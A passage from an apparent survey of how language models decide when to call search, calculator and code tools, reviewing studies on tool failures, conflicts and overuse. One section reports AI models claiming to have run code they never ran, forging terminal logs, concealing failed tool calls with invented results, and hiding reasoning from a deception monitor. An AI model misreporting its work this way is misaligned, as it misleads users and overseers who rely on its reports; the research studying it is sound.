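In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. Eight were purpose-built systems, including FLARE, and 27 were general measures of uncertainty. One of the simplest was mean entropy. The entropy of a token is −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of each possible token at that position. It is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many are plausible. All methods used Llama 3.1 8B and a search over Wikipedia, with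 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows three of them. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA require several facts, and those in the other two usually require one. DRAGIN works like FLARE but ignores common function words and composes its queries differently.

| Method | Natural Questions: accuracy (searches per question) | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AUROC, all six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
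| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) | – |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) | – |
| FLARE | 45.0% (2.07) | 64.8% (1.39) | 42.4% (2.85) | 0.51–0.62 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) | 0.46–0.58 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8% (0.88) | 65.0% (0.30) | 37.8% (0.93) | 0.62–0.74 |

The AUROC column shows how well each method separated questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't. FLARE and DRAGIN did little better than chance, so their good scores on 2WikiMultihopQA probably come from searching about three times per question rather than from choosing well when to search. Mean entropy separated the questions better. On TriviaQA, where searching every time lowered accuracy, it searched for fewer than a third of the questions and beat both fixed policies. On questions that need several facts, however, mean entropy scored almost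 eight points below DRAGIN, which makes it hard to agree with Moskvoretskii and colleagues that the uncertainty measures are comparable to the purpose-built systems there. Those questions need more than one search, and a method that decides only once whether to search can't provide that.

The type of question also affects which signal works. SeaKR, a system in the same comparison that reads the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.78 on the three datasets of single-fact questions and 0.37 to 0.56 on the other three. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) reports a similar difference. On TriviaQA, the five most useful predictors all measured the model's uncertainty, but on complex questions the type of question and the relevance of the retrieved text mattered more.

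Token entropy is also a doubtful signal for a reasoning model, because the final answer usually repeats the model's own working and so gets high probability. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) instead combines three signals after each reasoning step, none of which requires token probabilities: the model's stated confidence, how clearly a search for the people and places in the step favors certain documents, and whether repeated attempts agree. The signals are weighted using examples in which the researchers know how much a search helped, so the method targets tool benefit as well as need.

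*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) uses two probes to separate two reasons for doubt. One estimates whether the fact was rare in the model's training text, and the other estimates whether the text contained conflicting versions of it. The distinction is useful because a single search may supply a missing fact but may return only one side of a disputed one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Shin and colleagues (2026) state more generally that a search is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds. The football pages that gpt-oss-120b received for "Sky Blue" did not meet this condition.

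### Where a wrong result comes from

A calculator can return a wrong number because the model sent the wrong expression or because the tool is faulty. If the model meant to send `4817 * 6392` but sent `4817 * 6329`, correcting the expression fixes the problem. If it sent `4817 * 6392` and got anything other than 30790264, the fault is in the calculator or the software around it, and changing the expression won't help. Search adds a third case, in which the query was sensible and the search engine worked, but the page it found contradicts what the model would have answered.

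Mistakes in the model's own request are easiest to fix when they cause an error message. A calculator that requires an asterisk for multiplication rejects `15 x 58`, and the model can try again. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) found that programs that failed to run could still lead to right answers, because the failure made the model revise its work. Programs that ran but contained a logical mistake did more harm.

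Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, tested how models respond when a calculator returns a wrong answer to a correct request. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), with whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, and gave five models a false calculator result for each. The result had one wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. Models often copied it and invented a justification, and accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best result without a tool. A warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

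In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. GPT-4 judged at least 91% of the results correctly with every prompt, and the larger models spotted most of the errors even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. But all the models rejected far fewer wrong results when the true answer was above one million. A calculator is most useful for numbers that large, such as the one in the running example.

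### Whether newer models notice

More recent tests show the same weakness in newer models and in longer tasks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models tasks such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, and made one tool call go wrong in each trial. Some faults produced an error message, while others produced a plausible but false result, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Another model judged whether the tested model had treated the result as a problem.

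| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result, with no fault added | 26.8% |

The last row is the baseline for the second. Agents reported a problem in about a quarter of trials in which nobody had tampered with the tools, and a false value raised that rate by 32 percentage points, half as much as an error message did. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their plan more often.

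An instruction to check each result made no difference in the two Claude models that received it, which seems to contradict Sun, Min and colleagues. The tasks may explain the conflict, since a model can recalculate a small sum it doubts but has no independent way to know a share price or an account balance.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the error signal in 1,024 test cases where the tool returned nothing usable. When the result was marked "error", the models never presented an invented value as the tool's. When it was marked "ok" but the value was, for instance, blank, outdated or cut short, they reported dishonestly in up to 45.3% of cases. Tool developers can prevent some of these failures by labelling failed calls as failed.

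Automatic checks outside the model can catch other tool faults. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) found 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as missing fields or impossible numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. This again favors arithmetic over search, because software can test a number against a rule much more easily than a sentence.

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on 31 problems with tools, while hidden software falsified at most one result per attempt. In one case, the tool returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0, leaving out 3. Both models had perfect scores when the tools worked. The table shows their accuracy after a false result.

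| Checking | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None provided | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Required review before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different mathematical method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Optional checks helped little because the models often didn't make them. In the two optional conditions, 76 of 78 attempts that included a check ended in a correct answer, compared with 12 of 31 that included none. The models may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see, so these figures probably overstate how much checking every time would help. When review was required, each model wrongly questioned a correct result in one of 31 trials, but neither became less accurate.

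The perfect scores are also a best case. The fault affected only one call, so repeating the call fixed it, and the models did this in 11 of the 55 reviewed attempts. The problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. With a 40-digit product, a model would have to find the error without being able to work out the answer itself.

### When the tool and the model disagree

How much weight a result deserves depends on both p and q. Suppose the model's own answer is right with probability p and the tool's with probability q, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never coincide. If the answers differ, the probability that the tool is right is

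q(1 − p)/(1 − pq),

and the probability that the model is right is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The denominator is the probability that they are not both right. With some illustrative values, the formulas give very different advice.

| Case | p | q | Tool right | Model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long product, calculator | 0.85 | 0.999 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Obscure fact, search | 0.20 | 0.80 | 76% | 5% | 19% |
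| Well-known fact, search | 0.98 | 0.80 | 7% | 91% | 2% |

A model should therefore nearly always accept the calculator's answer over its own long multiplication, but it shouldn't drop a well-known fact just because one page contradicts it. The exception is a fact that may have changed since training, such as who holds an office. For such facts, p is lower than the model's familiarity with the subject suggests.

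Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, measured how often such conflicts arise. They had seven models, all now old, answer questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, once from memory and once with tools. These are the results for four of the models, as shares of all questions.

| Model | Answers differ | Only tool answer right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
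|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 4.8% | 18.9% | 24.9% |

The tool-based answer was more likely to be correct for GPT-4o and Llama, but the other two models did better from memory. The small Watt model probably made poor tool calls or misread the results, as Llama 3.2 3B did with its calculator, so q depends on the model as well as on the tool.

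When the researchers asked the models to settle the conflicts, GPT-4o kept its answer from memory in 41.9% of cases where only the tool was right, and followed the tool in 41.7% of cases where only memory was right. The paper describes these two measures inconsistently, so they are a rough guide, but GPT-4o seems to have chosen only slightly better than chance. Warning it about misinformation reduced the share of conflicting answers from 14.1% to 13.8%. Giving it additional retrieved text reduced it to 11.5%, though fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean more right answers.

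### Redoing work that was already correct

Some reasoning models have the opposite fault. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, gave DeepSeek-R1 a Python interpreter and found two wasteful habits. In "delayed code computation", the model works through a long calculation in text before running code. In "code result distrust", it recalculates a correct Python result by hand. This rarely helps, because a hand calculation that disagrees with a working interpreter is almost certainly wrong.

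When the model started a tedious calculation, the researchers interrupted its reasoning with a remark that Python could simplify the work. When it began to recheck a result, they inserted "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". On one competition problem about volumes, this saved about 5,000 tokens. They corrected solutions to 30 problems this way and used them as the starting point for training a model with 32 billion parameters. A second model learned from solutions that opened with only a general suggestion to use Python. The first model averaged 81.3% on five mathematics benchmarks and the second averaged 81.8%, but the first used 40% to 50% fewer tokens on a competition test.

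The models' use of code also changed. In the first model, 51.1% of programs calculated something new and 48.9% verified earlier reasoning. In the second, most programs verified earlier reasoning, although the paper gives the share as 68.2% in one place and 82.4% in another.

Training models to stop checking altogether would be a mistake. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, found that stronger models checked intermediate results and abandoned failed attempts more often than weaker ones. Training that encouraged this behavior improved two of the three models they tested. Li and colleagues discouraged only checks of Python's arithmetic and kept checks of whether the code expressed the problem correctly. This makes sense when the interpreter works, because the model's program is far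 more likely to be wrong than Python's arithmetic. But a model that has learned never to check a result could accept a wrong one from a broken tool.

### A rough check and a second call

Suppose a calculator returns 3,079,026.4 for 4,817 × 6,392. Rounding gives 5,000 × 6,000 = 30,000,000, about ten times as much. Even without knowing the exact answer, the model can be sure the result is wrong, because the product must be between 4,000 × 6,000 = 24,000,000 and 5,000 × 7,000 = 35,000,000. The digits look plausible, which suggests a misplaced decimal point. The fractional part is also a sign of an error, because the product of two whole numbers is a whole number.

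The model should then reread its call. If it wrote `481.7 * 6392`, the calculator correctly evaluated the wrong expression. If it wrote `4817 * 6392`, something went wrong after the model sent the call. Moving the decimal point would give the correct answer here, but that relies on a guess about the fault, and a second call takes very little time.

The second call should differ from the first, because a lasting fault would repeat the wrong result. The model could split the product into 4,800 × 6,392 = 30,681,600 and 17 × 6,392 = 108,664, which add up to 30,790,264. It could also use another tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, points out that such a failure can arise anywhere between the agent and the tool, including in the software that connects them. Two calculators behind the same faulty connection may therefore return the same wrong result.

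An estimate catches only large errors. For small ones, such as the single wrong digit in 30,780,264, the model can cast out nines. Checking the last digit would also catch the mistyped call, whose result ends in 3 instead of 4. These checks all take far fewer tokens than a full multiplication by hand. If the result passes, the model should use it without redoing the calculation. If two different calls still disagree, it should report the disagreement instead of picking one result.

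A model can roughly check a search result by asking whether the page covers the right subject and date and whether it supports the answer. A second search helps only if it finds an independent source, since two pages that copied the same error will agree.

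## Answering without a tool that was needed

When a model doesn't call a calculator it needed, the user may receive a precise-looking figure, such as 30,780,264, that no program computed. Some models also present such a figure as a program's output.

### A wrong number, an invented output and a false claim

Three different failures can put the same wrong product in front of a user.

| What the model did | What the user reads |
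|---|---|
| Worked out the product internally and made a mistake | 30,780,264 |
| Wrote a program, then wrote its output as well | `print(4817 * 6392)`, followed by a block labelled "Output" that contains 30780264 |
| Claimed to have used a tool it never called | "I ran this in Python and got 30,780,264" |

A model can also give the right answer alongside an invented output or a false claim. If it happens to produce 30,790,264, the user loses nothing this time, but may trust the next answer because they believe the model did a calculation that never took place.

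*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) makes a similar distinction in real chatbot conversations. In some, the model presented invented output as the result of running code, or claimed to have visited a web page. Some users objected, while others let the claim pass. In other conversations, the model solved algebra problems or worked out what a short piece of code would print, without saying how. The study doesn't count these answers as fabrications, but the model didn't tell users that it hadn't run a program. A few users typed in trivial sums, perhaps to find out how the chatbot worked, but these are a poor test because a model gets them right with or without a calculator.

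Working through a program in text is legitimate if the model labels the result as a prediction, but misleading when the user has asked for execution. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They report that difficult requests like this frequently led to deception, which they identified by reading the model's chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, they note, it can be unclear whether a false claim comes from confusion, eagerness to please or intent to deceive.

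Coding assistants, which can run programs, also misreport what they have done. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 86 incidents in which an assistant claimed, without evidence, to have taken an action, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as terminal logs. One assistant repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorized configuration change. Another crashed a program, then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame. These are collected incidents, so they show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

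### False claims from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the next major model, acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions.

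OpenAI tried to train GPT-5 not to do this. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example by disabling a tool or making it return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. The table combines results from that report with those OpenAI published for GPT-5.2, and shows how often the reasoning version of each model misrepresented what it had done or thought.

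| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need browsing, with a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks that cannot be completed | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The o3 and GPT-5 figures come from one report and the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures from another, so small differences between the middle columns mean little. The large improvement on broken tools came with GPT-5, and the next two versions improved little further. OpenAI says the rise in coding deception for GPT-5.2 is less serious than it looks. When a task didn't match the code the model was supposed to change, it tended to write the whole program from scratch, which was unintended but not a false claim of success.

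The figures for ordinary conversations also count invented citations and answers stated with more confidence than the model's reasoning supported. They rose sharply before they fell, and an unusual training bug may explain much of this. According to a passage from OpenAI's research quoted by the forum user Jayjader, the bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this made up most of its deceptive behavior after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same behavior among those it tracks, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The fall from 7.7% to 1.6% may therefore be due more to fixing one bug than to a general gain in honesty.

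OpenAI obtained the conversation figures with another model that reads chains of thought and flags deception. For the GPT-5 report, OpenAI tested this monitor on conversations the company had already classified. The monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations, and about 81% of its flags were correct. Where deception is rare, as in everyday use, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, so these rates are approximate.

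OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most recent results. One test gave models a task that would normally require a search, but no search tool. The older GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave out that the tool was missing. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against such behavior that its products include. Models have clearly improved since o3, but progress may become harder to measure because Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought.

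Models from other developers do this too. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models typically concealed their failure by guessing results, running unrequested simulations, switching to other sources or creating false files. In tests that supplied only unusable tool results, Sethi and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly in 14.1% of cases under a typical set of instructions. Dishonest responses included invented values and invented excuses, such as a claim that the model wasn't allowed to see account balances.

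### Tests on everyday calculations

The website Omni Calculator published the ORCA benchmark in November 2025, after testing five chatbots on 500 practical problems in areas such as finance, health and physics. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 got between 45% and 63% right. About a third of the errors involved rounding, and another third were calculation mistakes. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores don't describe current chatbots.

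An overall score of this kind also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from not using tools. A chatbot that runs code can still choose the wrong formula or round too early. To isolate the errors caused by doing arithmetic without a tool, an evaluator needs to know which answers came from a program.

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by requiring a program for every answer. Their 436 problems come from atmospheric science textbooks and are harder than household sums, but like those sums they ask for a number that follows from a description. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 97.6% right, and the much older Qwen2.5-72B got 41.1%. The strongest models' remaining errors came less from arithmetic than from judgment, such as using a familiar method that the question's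 conditions ruled out.

They also showed that multiple-choice tests can hide calculation errors. On 670 problems from an earlier test, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time but computed the right value only 60% of the time when the options were hidden. Some of the gap came from faulty answer keys, but after the researchers removed those problems and allowed for lucky guesses, a gap of 12 to 27 percentage points remained across the models. In some cases a model calculated a wrong number that wasn't among the options, then picked the nearest one. When a user asks for an invoice total, the model has no list of options it can use to correct a mistake.

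### Why models skip or invent a calculation

One explanation is that models imitate their training text, in which people mostly state answers without showing that they used a calculator, and code is often followed by its output. A model that continues this pattern answers directly or invents an output. The strongest evidence is that wording alone can change whether a model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues made tool calls almost disappear by asking a model to discuss code. Wording doesn't change what the model can do, so a judgment about difficulty can't explain most of that difference.

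Sometimes a model tries to call a tool and the call fails. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 13 mostly older models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The models reported a tool result when no tool had run in 0% to 42.5% of attempts, depending on the model. These are minimum figures, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge found.

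In the logs, 462 of the 469 attempts by commercial models in which no tool ran contained both a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of output. The surrounding software read the final answer first and ended the attempt without executing the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of attempts with this software and in 93.5% when it used its own built-in call format. The instructions also omitted the names of the tools' inputs, so models had to guess them and wrote, for example, `duration` where a tool expected `duration_minutes`.

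Much of the apparent underuse in this experiment was therefore a fault in the software, which didn't run tools that the model had requested. But the model itself invented the results. A model that requests the weather in Mumbai and states a temperature in the same output hasn't waited for the tool, so the temperature can only be a guess.

Grading may explain that second step. Kalai and colleagues describe how models are rewarded for guessing, and this reward favors inventing a result when no real one is available. Gurram's comparison of scoring methods shows that graders can be too generous. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on simple text matching, because its answers mentioned the right city or event, but 5.6% on a check against the tool records. Human reviewers made the same mistake when they saw only a description of the task, accepting eight plausible answers for which no tool had run.

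False claims fell in GPT-5 after OpenAI began to reward models for admitting failure, which supports this explanation. However, GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The browser bug in GPT-5.1 is more direct evidence that a badly designed reward can teach a model to misrepresent its use of tools.

Sethi and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, because they changed only the instructions. They compared several additions to the same prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

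| Instruction | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Base the answer on the value the tool returned | 14.1% |
| The same, plus an instruction to check the result | 6.5% |
| An instruction to check the result, in place of the original one | 4.5% |
| The original instruction, plus a required line stating whether retrieval succeeded or failed | 0.9% |

With the required line, the same model reported almost every failure honestly, so inability to recognize a bad result wasn't the main problem. The researchers conclude that the other prompts asked for an answer without naming an acceptable alternative. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. Adding the line to the prompts of three frameworks also reduced dishonest responses, for example from 28.3% to 6.1% for CrewAI. Every tool result in these tests was unusable,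 so the tests don't measure how often the line would make a model reject a good result.

The last explanation is that a model's confidence doesn't fall enough as numbers get longer, as Michael and colleagues' results on other kinds of question suggest. But Qwen3-30B called the calculator for every square that Wu and colleagues asked it to compute, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

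An evaluator could separate these explanations by asking the model to multiply longer and longer numbers and recording its confidence, its attempted tool calls and its accuracy without tools. If overconfidence is the cause, the model will stay confident and rarely call the tool even as its accuracy drops. Malformed calls would appear in the logs. If the model answers directly out of habit, rewording the request would change how often it calls the tool. The effect of grading is harder to isolate because the evaluator would need two copies of a model trained with different rewards.

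### Can longer reasoning replace the calculator?

Reasoning models now solve many calculations that earlier models needed a tool for, and some people conclude that tools are no longer necessary for arithmetic. Results from Ran and colleagues, who had models try the same 436 problems by writing a program or by reasoning in text, seem to support this. For models that can write working programs, accuracy differed by no more than about three percentage points between the two methods.

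This near tie is weak evidence about exact answers, because the test accepted any number within 5% of the correct one. It would accept the wrong product 30,780,264, for example. Approximate answers are good enough for many scientific questions but not for an invoice or an account number.

Working in text also took about 1.5 times as many tokens over the full test. Three difficult problems required working so long that it could exceed the output limit. The longest problem, which had 11 parts, needed fewer than 40 lines of Python. The difference between the methods was clearest for calculations that repeat until the result settles. In one, the size of a particle depends on a correction that depends on the size. Models working in text often made one substitution and stopped, while a program could repeat the step until the number no longer changed. For a single multiplication of long numbers,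 the difference in tokens can be even larger, judging by the thousands that models used in the tests by Kreitner and colleagues.

High accuracy on a single calculation may still be too low for a task that contains many. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% without written steps in the four-digit multiplication tests by Baherwani and colleagues. At that rate, an invoice that requires 50 such multiplications has only a 47% chance of being entirely right, if errors are independent. Written working would raise that chance, but a calculator would raise it further with less computation.

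Longer reasoning has made tools unnecessary for many single calculations, particularly where an approximate answer will do. A tool is still worth using when every digit matters, when a step has to be repeated many times or when the cost of tokens is important, unless the model can't use the tool. Two models adapted for climate science scored between 0.8% and 3.1% when Ran and colleagues required them to answer with a program, and did better when they answered in text.

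### What to say when no tool is available

Without a calculator, a model can still give a useful answer to 4,817 × 6,392. Rounding gives 4,800 × 6,400 = 30,720,000. Each factor is within 50 of its rounded value, so the product must be between about 30.2 million (4,750 × 6,350) and 31.3 million (4,850 × 6,450). An honest reply is "about 30.7 million, estimated without a calculator and accurate to within 2%".

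If the model writes out the full multiplication, it can give all eight digits, but the answer will be either exactly right or wrong by an unknown amount, since a mistake can occur in any column. A margin such as "within 2%" would therefore be misleading. The model should say that it worked out 30,790,264 without a calculator, and say how often it gets such products wrong. That rate should come from tests, because the model's own estimate may be poorly calibrated. If it gets 85% of similar products right, about one answer in seven is wrong.

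A model that can't run a program can predict the output, label it as a prediction and give the user the code to run. A model that can't look up a bank balance or today's temperature has nothing to estimate it from, so it should say that it couldn't get the value. Models rarely warn users that an answer might be unreliable. Of the 5,111 responses that Sethi and colleagues classified, only one gave a value with such a warning.

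Strict format requirements can make a model less likely to admit that it can't answer. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 questions about images after removing the images. The model answered anyway in 54% of cases when it could choose the form of its reply, and in 88.8% when the prompt set strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". For GPT-5.1 both figures were about 34%, so the format doesn't affect every model equally. A developer who needs a bare number can add a separate field for how the model obtained it, with values such as "calculated by a tool" and "estimated". Where possible, the application should fill in that field instead of the model, because the application has a record of whether a tool ran.

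## Calling a tool that was not needed

A model that sends 20 + 20 to a calculator wastes some tokens and a little time, but it still gets 40. However, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that needless calls also make answers worse, at least for easy mathematics.

### Calls on easy and hard questions

The researchers gave 16 models the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test. Each model first answered every question eight times without tools. Questions it got right in at least four of the eight runs counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. Each model then answered every question eight more times with a Python interpreter that it could use or ignore. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models.

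The table shows accuracy without and with the interpreter for eight of the models, and the average number of calls per question.

| Model | Simple: accuracy | Simple: calls | Complex: accuracy | Complex: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.33 |
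| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 0.09 | 26.1% → 54.5% | 0.10 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.9% → 96.9% | 1.20 | 19.3% → 52.7% | 1.83 |
| ReTool-32B | 98.1% → 91.8% | 3.09 | 13.0% → 12.2% | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% → 97.6% | 0.56 | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% → 39.4% | 0.70 | 23.2% → 8.9% | 0.58 |

Most models called the interpreter nearly as often on simple questions as on complex ones. On simple questions, 14 of the 16 models were less accurate with the interpreter. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and SimpleTIR-7B improved, and Claude's figures look wrong. Without tools, Claude got only about 36% of the whole test right, less than half the score of Llama 3.2 3B, which suggests a fault in the test.

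The threshold for "simple" is also low. A question counts as simple even when a model gets it right in only half of its attempts, although a tool that reliably gave the right answer would be well worth calling in that case. This matters little for the stronger models, which got nearly all of their simple questions right every time.

Zeng and colleagues also looked at calls to irrelevant tools. On a standard test in which none of the available tools is relevant to the question, the leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases, and open models did so in 62.5%.

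### How much of the fall is luck?

Part of the fall on simple questions was regression to the mean, and would have appeared without any tool. The researchers picked these questions because the model had done well on them, and some of that success was luck that a new set of runs would not repeat.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. In eight runs, about 64 of the questions will get at least four right answers and count as simple. They will average 61% in those runs and 50% in eight fresh runs, even with no tool involved. The other 36 questions will rise from 31% to 50%. If an evaluator gave the model a useless tool before the second set of runs, the tool would seem to lower scores on simple questions and raise them on hard ones.

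An evaluator could correct for this by collecting a second set of runs without tools, using the first set only to sort the questions and the second to compare with the tool runs. Zeng and colleagues used the same set for both, so their figures overstate the harm from tool use on simple questions and the benefit on complex ones.

Their figures also give a rough limit on the size of this error. Without a tool, the expected score on the whole test is the same in every set of runs, so the complex group must gain as many correct answers as the simple group loses through regression. GPT-5.2 had 1,260 simple questions and 59 complex ones. If regression took 4.27 points from the simple group, the complex group would have to gain 4.27 × 1,260/59 = 91 points and reach 102%, which is impossible. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

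| Model | Simple / complex questions | Fall on simple questions | Score the complex group would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,092 / 227 | 49.2 points | 260% |
| ReTool-32B | 1,270 / 49 | 6.3 points | 176% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 / 43 | 5.1 points | 161% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,137 / 182 | 16.8 points | 122% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 / 59 | 4.3 points | 102% |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 / 114 | 5.0 points | 79% |
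| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 / 196 | 11.5 points | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,274 / 45 | 1.6 points | 54% |

Regression can't fully explain the falls in the first five rows or those of Llama 3.1 8B and ZeroTIR-7B, all of which would need more than 100%. It is also unlikely to explain the rest. In the example where every question was a coin toss, the complex group gained 19 points, but Qwen3-8B's would have to gain 46 to explain its fall. A gain of 19 points would account for 0.9 points of GPT-5.2's fall and 0.7 points of Qwen3-8B's. Luck therefore affects the Qwen models' falls of about 1.5 points most.

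Scores on the whole test avoid the problem, because nobody selected its questions by their results. With the two groups combined, GPT-5.2 scored 95.3% without the interpreter and 91.5% with it. Of the 15 models for which the paper gives group sizes, 13 did worse with the interpreter.

### Did the calls cause it?

The decline is real, but tool calls may not have caused all of it. GPT-5.2 made one call for every ten runs on simple questions, so at least 90% of those runs contained no call. If calls alone had caused the 4.3-point decline, they would have to have turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least 43% of the runs that contained a call. The figure for GLM-4.6 is 55%. Rates this high seem implausible for strong models doing school mathematics in Python. Zeng and colleagues suggest that calls add text that interferes with the model's reasoning, but offering a tool changes the prompt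 even when the model never calls it. An evaluator could separate the effect of the calls from the effect of the changed prompt by keeping the prompt the same and blocking the calls.

The paper's results also vary considerably with the set-up. With the interpreter, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K works out at about 88% in one comparison and is 61% in another. That gap is far larger than the model's five-point fall on simple questions. On AIME, a competition mathematics test, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the questions that were simple for it fell from 99.8% to 52.3% with the interpreter. Lin and Xu found that an interpreter helped on competition problems, so a technical fault seems a more likely cause of this fall than a real loss of ability.

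Llama 3.2 3B called the interpreter often and lost 49 points, much as it did with a calculator in the tests by Wu and colleagues. It uses tools badly, so it does worse with them on both easy and hard questions.

### A finer measure of unaided ability

Zeng and colleagues also had models answer each GSM8K and AIME question 1,024 times without tools, then sorted the questions into 11 groups by success rate. With that many runs, the measured success rate is usually within about three percentage points of the true one, so chance had little effect on the sorting. They compared each group with eight runs in which the model could use the interpreter.

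For Qwen3-8B, the interpreter helped most on questions that the model got right 20% to 40% of the time on its own. Above about 80%, it lowered accuracy. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a model that already succeeds 99% of the time can lose far more accuracy than it can gain. But Qwen3-8B also overused the interpreter on easy questions, making an average of 2.2 calls on those it solved more than 90% of the time. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 underused it on hard questions, often making no call on those they solved less than 20% of the time.

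The researchers call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge what they can do alone. But their evidence is the number of tool calls, and they did not measure the models' confidence. A model that judged its ability accurately but called tools out of habit would produce the same pattern.

### Training that reduced the calls

If most of the extra calls are useless, a model should be able to drop them without losing accuracy. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training models in two ways.

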